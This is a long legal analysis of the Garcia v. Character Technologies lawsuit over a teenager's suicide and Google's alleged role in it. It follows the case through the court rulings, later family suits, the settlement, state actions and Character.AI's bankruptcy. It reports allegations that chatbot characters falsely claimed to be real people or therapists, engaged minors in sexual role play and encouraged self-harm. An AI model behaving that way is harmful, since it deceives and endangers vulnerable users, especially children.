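Conway also let Garcia continue with a claim for deceptive trade practices. Plaintiffs making such a claim must say exactly what the misleading statements were. Conway accepted that Garcia had done so by describing characters that insisted they were real people and others that posed as psychologists or therapists. She attributed the characters to all the defendants and did not cite any misleading statement by Google itself. Goldman regarded the characters' claims to be real as part of the app's content rather than marketing, and thought the therapist characters were closer to a game than to an offer of professional services.

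Another claim relied on a Florida criminal law against simulating sexual activity live online when the viewer is under 16. Garcia argued that breaking this law was negligence in itself. Conway let the claim continue because neither side had properly explained whether the conversations counted as simulated sexual activity. She did not discuss whether Google had the intent the law requires. Goldman complained about that omission and said she had also failed to address whether text alone could be a simulation.

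### Unjust enrichment: models and messages

Google's lawyers argued that Google had received no direct benefit from Setzer. Garcia's lawyers suggested that Google might have benefited from its access to models that Character.AI trained on its users' data, and possibly from access to the data itself, including Setzer's.

Florida law requires the plaintiff to have given the benefit directly to the defendant. In the May 2025 order, Conway rejected the argument about the models because any benefit Google received through them was indirect. Garcia therefore could not rely on the August 2024 licence alone, although it was the best-documented way Google might have gained from her son's messages.

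Garcia could still pursue the claim that Google had access to the messages themselves. A benefit can count as direct even if it passes through another company, provided the defendant profited directly and was involved in taking it from the plaintiff. Conway said discovery might prove the allegation false. Garcia's lawyers had claimed only to have "raised a question of fact" about whether Google had direct access.

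The defendants also argued that Setzer had received the use of the app in return for his money and data. Conway would not yet say that this was adequate compensation, or that the user agreement covered all the data the company had collected. Garcia also said she was cancelling any contract her son had made, as the law often allows for minors' contracts.

Goldman strongly disagreed with this part of the ruling. Courts do not usually ask whether each side of a contract got a good deal, and almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to improve its services. If that were unjust enrichment, he argued, much of privacy law would be unnecessary. His criticism is less persuasive when applied to Google, which had no user agreement with Setzer for Character.AI. If Google had read his messages without his permission, it could not simply say that he had received the app in exchange.

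### Whether the app was a product and its output was speech

Google's position also depended on two arguments that Character.AI made for all the defendants. The first was that the app was a service, not a product, in which case Google could not be liable for supplying part of a product. The second was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the app's output, which might defeat most or all of the claims.

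Courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products, but they disagree about apps. Conway cited a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, who sued Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim was about its design, not any ideas in it.

Conway made the same distinction in the May 2025 order. Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Most of these defects are harder to connect with Google, which could have supplied the model without having anything to do with how the startup checked ages or handled complaints. The characters' human mannerisms are the exception, because Conway treated them both as a design choice in the app and as the defect in the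 part that Google allegedly supplied. They are also the feature closest to expression, since they consist largely of words.

Goldman considered the distinction unworkable. He argued that intangible things are never products, that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them.

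The defendants based their First Amendment argument on the right of Character.AI's users to receive information. Garcia's lawyers described the chatbot's replies as "probabilistic computations" that expressed nobody's ideas, and argued that even if they were speech, the First Amendment would not protect replies that encouraged a child to kill himself. The defendants wrote in reply that no court had ruled AI-generated speech "categorically unprotected" and that Garcia wanted this court to be the first, according to MLex's *Character.ai, Google files replies to dismiss US case over teen suicide* (2025).

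Conway allowed the defendants to assert their users' rights, as earlier courts had let a beer seller challenge a law for its customers. But she said they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. They had compared the app to video games and social media without showing how it resembled them in ways that mattered. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves content decisions to an AI system. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

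Goldman replied that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the issue is who is speaking. He added that Barrett had been thinking aloud in a separate opinion that does not bind other courts. The free-speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Because Conway had left the speech question open, Google could raise it again at summary judgment or on appeal.

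### The founders and the claim that failed

Shazeer and De Freitas had also argued that a court in Florida had no power over them because they lacked a sufficient connection to the state. Garcia's lawyers agreed that the usual grounds did not apply, and relied instead on the alter-ego rule, which extends a court's power over a company to its shareholders if the plaintiff can meet the test for piercing the corporate veil.

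Conway found that some of the allegations could conceivably support this, including the claim that the founders had formed the startup to avoid Google's safety rules. She let Garcia look for evidence and allowed the two men to raise the objection again after 90 days. This part of the May 2025 order applied only to the founders. Conway did not treat Character.AI as an extension of Google, and none of her rulings against Google depended on doing so.

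Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She dismissed it against all the defendants, including Google, and did not let Garcia rewrite it. Florida courts require conduct so outrageous that it typically involves offensive physical contact, and Setzer's conversations all took place through electronic devices. The conduct must also be aimed at the person suing, unless that person was present to see it, and Garcia did not learn of the conversations until after her son died.

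### How each side read the ruling

Google spokesperson José Castañeda said the company strongly disagreed, and denied that it had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025). This contradicted the component part theory, but Conway could not weigh the denial against Garcia's allegations on a motion to dismiss.

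Garcia's lawyers overstated parts of their victory. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they said the First Amendment did not apply and the chatbot's outputs were not protected speech, but Conway had declined to decide that question. They also said the founders' personal involvement put them under the court's jurisdiction, but she had only postponed that decision.

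Conway found the allegations about Google's contribution to the app sufficient. Law360 reported this as a finding of "sufficient evidence", but Google had not yet had to produce evidence in its defence. Bergman, who had been less careful in his comments about digital infrastructure, told Law360 that the court "did not pick winners or losers" and had only allowed his side to move forward.

Google had no automatic right to appeal immediately, because a defendant in federal court usually has to wait until the case ends. Conway ordered the remaining defendants to answer the amended complaint by 10 June 2025.

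## June 2025 to January 2026: more lawsuits and the settlement

By late June 2025 Google had asked Conway for permission to appeal early. A federal judge can allow this if a ruling involves a controlling legal question, judges could reasonably disagree about the answer, and an immediate appeal might end the case sooner. The Eleventh Circuit would then have to agree to hear the appeal. Google also asked Conway to pause the case in the meantime. Character Technologies also asked to appeal early, according to FIRE, which supported the request on free-speech grounds.

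### Conway refuses an early appeal

Two trade groups to which Google belongs backed its request. In their brief of 25 June, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) argued that Conway had mistaken ordinary configuration for special treatment. They wrote that Character.AI had only done what every business customer does, which is to pick tools from a cloud company's catalogue and set them up for its own needs. If this was enough for liability, they argued, people could sue Cloudflare for speeding up a harmful website or Stripe for processing its payments.

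The brief's point about configuration is good, because nothing public describes a service that Google built only for Character.AI. Its warning about other companies is less convincing. Conway had also required actual knowledge of the wrong, and she inferred it from Google's research on LaMDA, which Character.AI had allegedly built on. The brief did not discuss that allegation, and Stripe has no similar history with the shops whose payments it handles.

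Conway rejected four outside briefs as unhelpful, the legal newsletter Mealey's reported in *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia's lawyers accepted that the legal questions might be important or influential but argued that answering them would do little to advance the case, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

By 15 July Conway had refused both companies an immediate appeal. She reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals judges would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations to decide the question, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The first reason applied to Google because, even if it had won on aiding and abetting, Garcia could still have pursued it as the maker of a component part, with many of the same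 witnesses and documents. The case settled before Google could appeal in the ordinary way.

### The complaint of July 2025

On 1 July, while Conway was considering the appeal requests, Garcia's lawyers filed a second amended complaint. Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., joined as a plaintiff. The lawyers removed Alphabet as a defendant and cut the claims that Conway had dismissed or that the two sides had agreed to drop, which left ten claims.

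The lawyers also added detail to the aiding and abetting claim against Google and to their description of how the app worked, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). Conway had already let the claim proceed, but her ruling on Google's knowledge rested on a chain of inferences, and Google could attack each of them at summary judgment. More specific allegations would help the lawyers justify demands for Google's internal records. The new complaint also made an early appeal less useful, because Conway had ruled on the version it replaced.

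### What Shazeer swore about Google

Conway had given Garcia 90 days to look for evidence that the court had jurisdiction over the founders. Garcia's lawyers sent Shazeer written requests on 28 May. By 19 August he had handed over about 430 documents and renewed his motion to dismiss, with a sworn declaration. Garcia later attached the motion and declaration to her Senate testimony. Parts of the declaration also directly concern Google.

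Shazeer swore that he and his colleagues began developing a new language model after they founded the startup. He said the model drew on research he had done and published at Google but contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. His account contradicts the allegation that the model was "initially built at Google". Conway had said that Google would not be a component supplier if the startup had only used technology that Google had made public, which is the situation Shazeer described.

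Shazeer had an obvious interest in denying it, because he was a defendant and was working for Google again. Garcia's lawyers could have tested his account by comparing the startup's early code with Google's. No such comparison has become public, which leaves his sworn denial and an allegation that the lawyers made only on information and belief.

He also swore that the startup got the vast majority of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, so it must have launched mostly on other companies' machines. This weakens Garcia's claim that the product would not have existed without Google's chips, a claim Conway had relied on for both theories against Google. It helps Google less with the period that mattered most to Garcia, because her son began using the app in April 2023 and the Google Cloud contract followed in May.

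Shazeer said that contract followed a competitive process in which the startup had considered another provider. If so, Google won an ordinary customer, and the startup could have bought its computing elsewhere. His account is harder to reconcile with his statement in Google Cloud's 2023 announcement that the startup had recognised the strength of Google's technology "from day one", although "vast majority" is consistent with some use of Google's cloud before 2023.

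The declaration also confirms that the startup's $193 million came from two funding rounds, with about $43 million from the first.

Shazeer denied the alleged plan to leave Google and come back, swearing that he did not consider returning until about November 2023. Before deciding, he met with Meta, OpenAI and xAI to discuss joining them instead. He would have had little reason to do that if he had arranged his return in 2021. Reuters also reported in November 2023 that Google was in talks to invest in the startup, so the two companies may have been growing closer while Setzer was still using the app.

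### The blacked-out evidence

Garcia's lawyers replied on 8 September with a brief citing sworn testimony from both founders. They argued that Shazeer had created the startup to escape Google's safeguards and later sell the product back to Google. In one passage, they accused both "Shazeer and Google" of using the startup to bypass those safeguards.

The public cannot check much of this, because the most important passages are redacted in the version of the brief that Garcia gave the Senate. The redactions cover Shazeer's testimony about why he left, what he knew of Google's safety concerns and how much he earned from the August 2024 deal. The licence agreement between Google and the startup was an exhibit, but its terms are not in the public brief.

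One partly hidden passage may help Google. The lawyers wrote that Shazeer's employment contract with Google restricted what he could do after leaving, and they implied that he ignored a restriction almost immediately. If he did, Google is less likely to have planned his departure with him. The lawyers could answer that Google took no action over the breach, which would suggest that it approved.

The lawyers' argument about Shazeer is also hard to reconcile with some of the claims against Google. They argued that he was responsible for the startup's actions because his control over it was "absolute" and he alone controlled its direction, board and operations. But they had alleged in Texas that Google "directed and controlled" the app's design, and a jury would have found it hard to believe both. The aiding and abetting claim avoids this problem because it doesn't require Google to have controlled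 the startup.

The brief came with a declaration from Timnit Gebru, the former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. She pointed to the end of the "stochastic parrots" paper, which warned that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". This warning is much closer to Garcia's case than the passage Conway had quoted about readers finding meaning in text. Gebru called the sentence a warning to her peers at Google, though it addresses the whole field.

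Gebru also swore in her declaration that Google asked her to take her name off the paper, that she refused after getting no answer to her questions about the decision, and that Google fired her in December 2020. She can therefore describe first-hand what Google had heard about language models in general, but not what it knew about Character.AI, because she left 11 months before Shazeer and De Freitas founded the startup.

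None of the evidence made public by September 2025 shows anyone at Google designing the app or discussing its dangers to teenagers. Internal Google records might have shown this, and discovery was due to continue until 4 May 2026. In December 2025, the two sides were still arguing over whether a founder could leave the case, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

### Three more families sue

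On 15 and 16 September 2025, three more families sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Alphabet. Two of the cases were in Colorado and one was in New York. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which brought the cases with the law firm McKool Smith, described the allegations in a press release.

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, aged 13. Her parents alleged that characters drew her into sexual conversations and isolated her from family and friends. They said she had told the app several times that she planned to take her own life and that it had not directed her to sources of help.

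"Nina", a 15-year-old from Saratoga County, New York, loved storytelling, and her mother thought Character.AI was helping her with creative writing. According to the lawyers, the app's characters engaged her in sexual role play and she withdrew from the people around her. In December 2024, her mother read about Setzer's death and blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide. She survived, stopped using the app and, the lawyers said, recovered.

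"T.S.", a 13-year-old from Larimer County, Colorado, needed a smartphone for health apps because of a medical condition. Her parents blocked internet and app access on it and vetted every app she asked for. In August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI anyway, and that its characters had held obscene conversations with her.

The dates affect what each family could have proved about Google. Juliana died before Google Play gave the app an award and Google reportedly warned the startup about teenagers' safety, and nine months before Google licensed the technology. Her parents would have relied on the same early evidence as Garcia, mainly LaMDA and the cloud contract.

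T.S.'s parents would have found it easier to argue that Google knew of the danger. Garcia had sued in October 2024, so by the summer of 2025 Google had known for months about detailed allegations of sexual conversations between the app and a child. Google disputed its responsibility, but it could hardly say that nobody had raised the danger. The parents would have had more difficulty showing that Google was still giving the startup substantial help. A Character.AI spokeswoman had said in March 2025 that the companies had no ongoing relationship, although Google Play still carried the app.

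### The Play store rating and Family Link

The September cases added allegations about Google's own products. The first was that Google Play's age rating fraudulently described the app to parents as suitable for children as young as 13. Nina's mother made this claim against Google specifically.

Accounts of the app's age rating differ. The press release refers to 13 in one place and 12 in another. CBS News reported that Google and Apple had both rated the app for ages 12 and up, and that by September 2025 it was rated "Teen" on Google Play and 17+ in Apple's store. The 12+ category was Apple's, and Google Play's "Teen" means 13 and over in the United States, so the two stores may never have used the same rating.

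Unlike the claims about the app's design, the rating claim does not require a parent who chose the app because of its rating in Google's store to prove where the language model came from or who supplied the chips. But fraud normally requires a false statement that the speaker knew was false or made without caring whether it was true. If the rating came from the startup's answers to a questionnaire, Google could say that the startup had misled it too. It could also argue that Section 230 protects a store that passes on information from a developer. The families would have answered that the rating was Google's own statement to parents.

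Plaintiffs in one of the new complaints accused the "computer programmers who made and distributed" the app of having "slapped a safe for kids rating on it", according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). This wording gives Google some support, because it describes the founders more naturally than Google.

The families' second allegation was that Google's Family Link app, which lets parents manage a child's apps, content and screen time, had not adequately protected their children, according to International Business Times UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'*. T.S.'s parents had used the app to block her access.

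If Family Link let through a website or app that T.S.'s parents had blocked, Google would be answering for a defect in its own product and would have a poor defense. It would have a good one if she used a device that Family Link did not cover. In their press release, the lawyers blame "device and app backdoors" but don't explain how she reached Character.AI. This claim would also apply only to families who used Family Link, and Setzer's case included nothing similar.

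Google responded publicly that it was "focused on our own platforms, where we insist on intensive safety testing and processes", CBS News reported. The statement distances Google from Character.AI's design but not from the new allegations, which involve Google's own platforms, Google Play and Family Link.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, and it introduced a system to check users' ages. The families and the companies settled less than three months later, before a jury heard the claims about Google's own products.

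### The settlement of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Garcia's lawyers and all the remaining defendants told Conway that they had reached their settlement in principle through mediation. The four other cases settled at the same time appear to be the Texas case and the three September cases, all brought by the same law firm.

| Case | Federal court | Young people | Under 18 at the settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|
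| Garcia | Middle District of Florida | Sewell Setzer III | Died in 2024, aged 14 |
| A.F. | Eastern District of Texas | J.F. and B.R. | B.R. only |
| Peralta and Montoya | Colorado | Juliana Peralta | Died in 2023, aged 13 |
| E.S. and K.S. | Colorado | T.S. | Yes |
| P.J. | Northern District of New York | Nina | Yes |

The parties did not disclose the terms, so it is not known how much the families received, whether Google paid any of it, or whether the companies promised to change anything. Nearly a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center said in a joint statement about youth safety, which Duffy quoted, that the families "will continue their education and advocacy efforts". The settlement evidently did not stop them from speaking about AI safety. Google did not join the statement or respond to CNN's request for comment.

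Conway dismissed the Garcia case the same day, according to Legal Newsline. JURIST reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended on 7 April 2026. Courts often close a case this way once they hear of a settlement, so the dismissal was not a ruling that Garcia's claims had failed.

The parties also filed motions to pause cases while they completed the agreement, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). The settlements still needed final terms and court approval, AFP reported. News coverage does not give a final outcome for each of the other four cases. Law360's coverage of the Peralta case, for example, ends with the January announcement.

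Court approval matters most for the children who were still under 18. A child generally cannot make a binding settlement, and a parent's interests may differ from the child's: a parent might want quick payment when the child will need years of treatment. A judge therefore checks whether the agreement is fair to the child, often reviews the lawyers' fees, and may order that the money be protected until the child is an adult. J.F. was 17 when his family sued in December 2024, so he had turned 18 by the time of the settlement and could decide for himself whether to settle. The rules for settling a case over a death vary by state and depend partly on who is entitled to the money.

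### What the settlement means in law

The settlement ended these families' disputes with Google and the other defendants, but it did not prevent other families or state governments from suing over the same app.

No court decided whether the families' allegations were true. Under the federal rules of evidence, another family could not use the settlement itself to prove that Google was at fault. The rule exists because companies would be reluctant to settle if each payment could be used as evidence against them in the next case.

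The settlement does not by itself erase the May 2025 order. Parties sometimes ask a judge to withdraw a ruling as part of their deal, but none of the reports on the settlement by CNN, AFP, Fortune and JURIST mentions such a request. Lawyers can therefore still cite Conway's reasoning on component parts and on aiding and abetting.

Conway's ruling does not bind other federal trial judges, even in her own court, and no appeals court reviewed it. She was also applying Florida law, on which Florida's courts have the final word. A later judge might find her reasoning persuasive, or might agree with Google that renting out computers is not substantial help. A plaintiff who cites the order would still need evidence.

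### Why Google might have settled

Google has not explained why it settled, so its reasons can only be inferred. The timing suggests that one was to limit how much evidence came out. The deadline for discovery was four months away, and Garcia's lawyers had already questioned both founders under oath. If the case had continued, they could have demanded more internal messages about LaMDA, the cloud contract and the August 2024 deal. Some of that material would probably have become public at a trial, even if none of it proved Garcia's case. Shazeer and De Freitas, by then Google employees, would also have had to answer questions about a child's death in open court.

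A jury trial was a risk for similar reasons. Google's best arguments were about the limits of a supplier's responsibility, while Garcia could show jurors her son's conversations. Google might have avoided a trial by winning summary judgment, and Shazeer's declaration gave it useful evidence on the model and the chips. But his account was open to challenge, and the September cases would have continued in other courts. Those cases included claims about the Play store and Family Link, which his declaration did not address.

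Five cases in four states would have taken up Google executives' time and kept the story in the news. Settling them together avoided this and removed the risk that one judge would order the release of documents the other families could use. Legal fees alone are a weak explanation for the settlement, because Google could easily afford them.

Whether Google feared a bad ruling on appeal is harder to assess. An Eleventh Circuit decision against Google would have bound federal judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and could have worried companies that rent out computers for AI. But Google had asked for an appeal in June 2025, so it evidently thought then that it could win. An appeal after a trial would have been less attractive because the judges would have had a jury's verdict and a full record of evidence.

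Character.AI may have wanted a deal most, since it was the main defendant in every case and was trying to keep its business going under new restrictions on its youngest users. Google may have joined mainly because it would otherwise have been the only wealthy company still facing the families. The families also had reason to settle, because they could have spent years in court and then lost their claims against Google at summary judgment or on appeal.

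## After the settlement: state lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement became public, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, in state court.

### Kentucky sues the founders but not Google

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains five claims, covering deceptive business practices, the exploitation of children's data, breaches of two sets of state privacy rules, and unjust enrichment. Coleman asked the court to order changes to the app, take away the defendants' profits and impose a penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer protection law. A state bringing such claims does not have to prove that the app caused a particular child's death, which would have been one of Garcia's hardest tasks.

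Garcia had treated Google's caution about LaMDA as evidence that Google knew the technology was dangerous. Kentucky's lawyers used the same history against the two founders, portraying Google as the careful employer they had left. They alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas knew of Google's concerns, had co-authored a paper that left important safety work for later, and launched Character.AI before anyone had done that work. They also quoted a 2023 interview in which Shazeer guessed that large companies had "concerns around launching products that can say anything".

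The two founders left Google seven months before Blake Lemoine called LaMDA sentient in June 2022, but the lawyers placed their departure afterward. They wrote that the founders left despite knowing that Google had decided against releasing LaMDA after Lemoine's claim. The founders could still have learned from the controversy before they opened their own app that September.

Kentucky also made a weaker claim than Garcia about where the technology came from. Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google, while Kentucky alleged that the founders personally coded much of Character.AI's model and set up the company to sell "similar conversational architecture". A similar design does not count as a Google component under the reasoning in Conway's May 2025 order.

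Coleman has not explained why he left Google out. One likely reason is that consumer protection law mainly covers what a business tells and sells to the public, and Character.AI did most of that itself.

Coleman first filed the complaint with many passages blacked out, then filed the full text on 7 October 2026. According to the Reuters article *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), the full text includes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting, and an email in which a user reported that a chatbot had urged them to jump off a bridge. Horwitz cautioned that the circumstances of the chats were unclear. A Google spokesman told him that the company had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

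These conversations took place after the founders had returned to Google, so Kentucky must either connect them to decisions the two men made earlier or use them only against Character.AI. The conversations would also be hard to use against Google. Character.AI was by then moving to openly available models developed by other companies, so someone harmed in 2025 would struggle to show that the model came from Google.

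Pennsylvania sued over the app in May 2026, but it is unclear whether Google is a defendant. Private litigation may also be continuing. In December 2026, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* listed private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm among the company's problems, but did not identify the cases or their defendants. Some or all of them may be the ones that settled in January.

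### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, five days after Kentucky released the full complaint. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Adams had held the job for less than a month. Disney had hired his predecessor, Karandeep Anand, in September as its first chief technology officer, and Siegler noted that many of the startup's technical staff went with Anand.

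Legal trouble contributed to the bankruptcy, but the app also cost more to run than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from Adams's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million in a month.

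Salaries and benefits came to $19.7 million over the same eight months, or about $2.5 million a month. Computing and staff together therefore cost about $9.5 million a month, which is $4.2 million more than the company took in during its best month, so it would have lost money even with no legal fees or other bills. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) likewise reported that the company considered its legal costs a contributing cause but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

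The lawsuits may have done more damage than these figures show. A company facing claims over children's deaths will find it harder to raise money, and Character.AI needed new money to survive. Bot Mutiny also reported that many employees left because they had begun to question whether the company could survive in the long term.

Google's August 2024 deal may have made the bankruptcy harder to avoid, because it took away the founders, who were probably the startup's best hope of raising more money. But Character.AI was already losing money, and Adams told the court that it had struggled with profitability "at all times". Its computing costs were highest in the year of the deal and fell by about half afterwards, partly because it stopped developing its own large models.

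### The money Character.AI owed Google

Character.AI estimated in its court filings that its assets and liabilities were each between $50 million and $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). Google held the largest unsecured claim the company disclosed, about $4.1 million in trade debts, which are unpaid bills for goods or services. An unsecured claim is one with no property pledged to guarantee it.

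The debt is modest, a little over half of what the startup spent on computing in an average month of 2026. It looks like an ordinary unpaid bill from a supplier and doesn't indicate that Google was financing Character.AI. But it suggests that the two companies were still doing business long after March 2025, when a Character.AI spokeswoman said they had no ongoing relationship. If the bills were for cloud services, Google was still supplying computing power to the app almost two years after Garcia sued.

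Someone injured in 2025 or 2026 could use that to argue that Google kept helping the startup after learning of the families' allegations, which T.S.'s parents would have found hard to prove. Google could respond by citing the limits Character.AI placed on users under 18 in late 2025.

Injury claims are normally unsecured, like Google's claim for unpaid bills, so in the bankruptcy Google and a family would usually be paid from the same pool of money, in proportion to the size of their claims.

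### Disney's bid and the auction

Character.AI entered bankruptcy with a buyer for part of its business. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children.

Disney was the "stalking horse", a bidder that agrees to an opening price before an auction so that the seller has at least one offer. A stalking horse usually gets some protection in return. Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, reported that the rules gave Disney a $700,000 fee and required a rival to offer at least $21.7 million.

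In the NPR piece *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, McKim (2026) described Google's 2024 deal as a unique route to "acquiring" Character.AI. But by 2026, Disney had also hired the startup's chief executive and much of its staff and taken a non-exclusive licence, for less than 1% of what Google had reportedly paid.

The auction took place on 1 December. Disney won the licence at its original price, along with some of Character.AI's legal claims. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International reported that $24.7 million of that was cash. Immersive Holdings would buy the app if that sale fell through. Character.AI expected to complete both sales around 31 December if the court approved them, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

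The most contested asset was users' conversation records. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a court notice asking for privacy and child safety protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) said they worried that a new owner could reverse the limits on younger users, because Character.AI had adopted those limits voluntarily. Several of these states had begun investigating the company after Garcia sued.

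Rijo reported that in early November Judge Brendan Shannon was preparing to overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, although the rules no longer included a clause that treated silence as consent. The states filed again on 20 November. By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, including Kentucky and Pennsylvania, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

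They appear to have won at least part of what they wanted. Under the terms announced in December, Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adult users' accounts and chat histories would move with the app so people could keep using them.

Character.AI's models may have learned from children's accounts, and removing the accounts does not undo that. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether the company had a legal right to the data. The argument could also apply to Google, which licensed the startup's models in 2024. Garcia's lawyers had asked for models built with improperly obtained data to be deleted, but the settlement ended her case before any court considered the request.

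### What bankruptcy does to injury claims

When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most lawsuits against it. Without the stay, the first people to win judgments could leave nothing for the rest. An injured person instead files a claim in the bankruptcy case. If the parties cannot agree on the value of a personal injury or wrongful death claim, a federal trial court normally decides it, not the bankruptcy judge.

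The stay has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can generally continue to seek an order against Character Technologies and have a court set the amount of any penalty, but it cannot collect the money outside the bankruptcy.

The exception matters because the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. In such a sale, the buyer gets the property and the proceeds go to the creditors. This is meant to protect the buyer from the seller's old debts, including many claims that successor liability rules might otherwise allow. The new owner would still have to obey Kentucky's laws when running the app.

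The stay normally protects only the bankrupt company. If a family had a case pending against both Character.AI and Google, the claims against Google could go ahead. So could Kentucky's claims against Shazeer and De Freitas.

Judges occasionally extend the stay to a co-defendant when a judgment against it would in effect be a judgment against the bankrupt company. In *A.H. Robins v. Piccinin* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed this for co-defendants of the maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. Google might try the same argument if Character.AI had promised to cover its losses from lawsuits over the app. Companies often make such promises in contracts, but the terms between Google and Character.AI are not public.

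Bankruptcy could also raise questions about the August 2024 payments to Character.AI's investors. A bankrupt company can sometimes recover money it paid out while insolvent, or money whose payment left it with too little to operate, if it didn't get fair value in return. The federal rule covers the two years before the filing, and the deal was announced 26 months before it, but state laws often allow four years. Such a claim would be difficult because the startup kept operating for more than two years after the deal.

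### Why the bankruptcy cannot easily free Google

Companies and individuals that share a bankrupt firm's legal problems have sometimes tried to settle them through its bankruptcy. The best-known attempt involved Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, had taken billions of dollars out of it. They had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, but they offered to return up to $6 billion if the court protected them from opioid lawsuits, including those of people who had not agreed to the deal.

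In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that bankruptcy law does not allow a reorganisation plan to cancel people's claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless those people consent. The dissenting judges warned that the ruling would deprive opioid victims of a settlement that most of them supported.

Google therefore could not pay Character.AI's creditors in exchange for a court order ending every family's claims against Google. It could still settle with families who agreed. Character.AI could also give up its own claims against Google, since those belong to the company.

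The Supreme Court did not decide what counts as consent or rule on plans that pay the affected claims in full. Lower courts have disagreed about whether someone who ignores a mailed notice has agreed to give up a claim.

### Who pays when the startup cannot

A family that wins against both a startup and its backer may be unable to collect the full award. State law determines how much the backer owes.

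Suppose a jury awards a family $20 million and finds the startup 80% at fault and its backer 20%. Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the backer owes $4 million and the family must seek the other $16 million from the startup. If the startup's bankruptcy pays 10% of that claim, the family receives $1.6 million from the startup and $5.6 million in all.

Under joint liability, the family can collect the whole $20 million from the backer. The backer may then seek reimbursement from the startup for the $16 million it paid on the startup's behalf, but it would recover at most $1.6 million. It might recover nothing, because bankruptcy law generally disallows a co-defendant's reimbursement claim until the co-defendant has paid. The backer therefore bears the loss from the startup's insolvency, which the family would bear under several-only liability.

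The four states where families sued Google use different combinations of these rules. The New York figure below assumes that $5 million of the award is for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and the remaining $15 million is for pain and suffering.

| State | Usual rule for a backer 20% at fault | What it owes | When it could owe the whole $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Pays only its share, in product liability as well as negligence cases | $4 million | Intentional wrongs, and a few kinds of case set out in statute |
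| Texas | Pays only its share unless it is more than 50% at fault | $4 million | It acted in concert with another, intending harm, and committed one of a list of crimes |
| Colorado | Pays only its share | $4 million | It consciously conspired in a common plan to commit the wrong |
| New York | Pays all economic losses but only its share of the rest | $8 million | It acted knowingly or intentionally, and in concert, or showed reckless disregard for safety |

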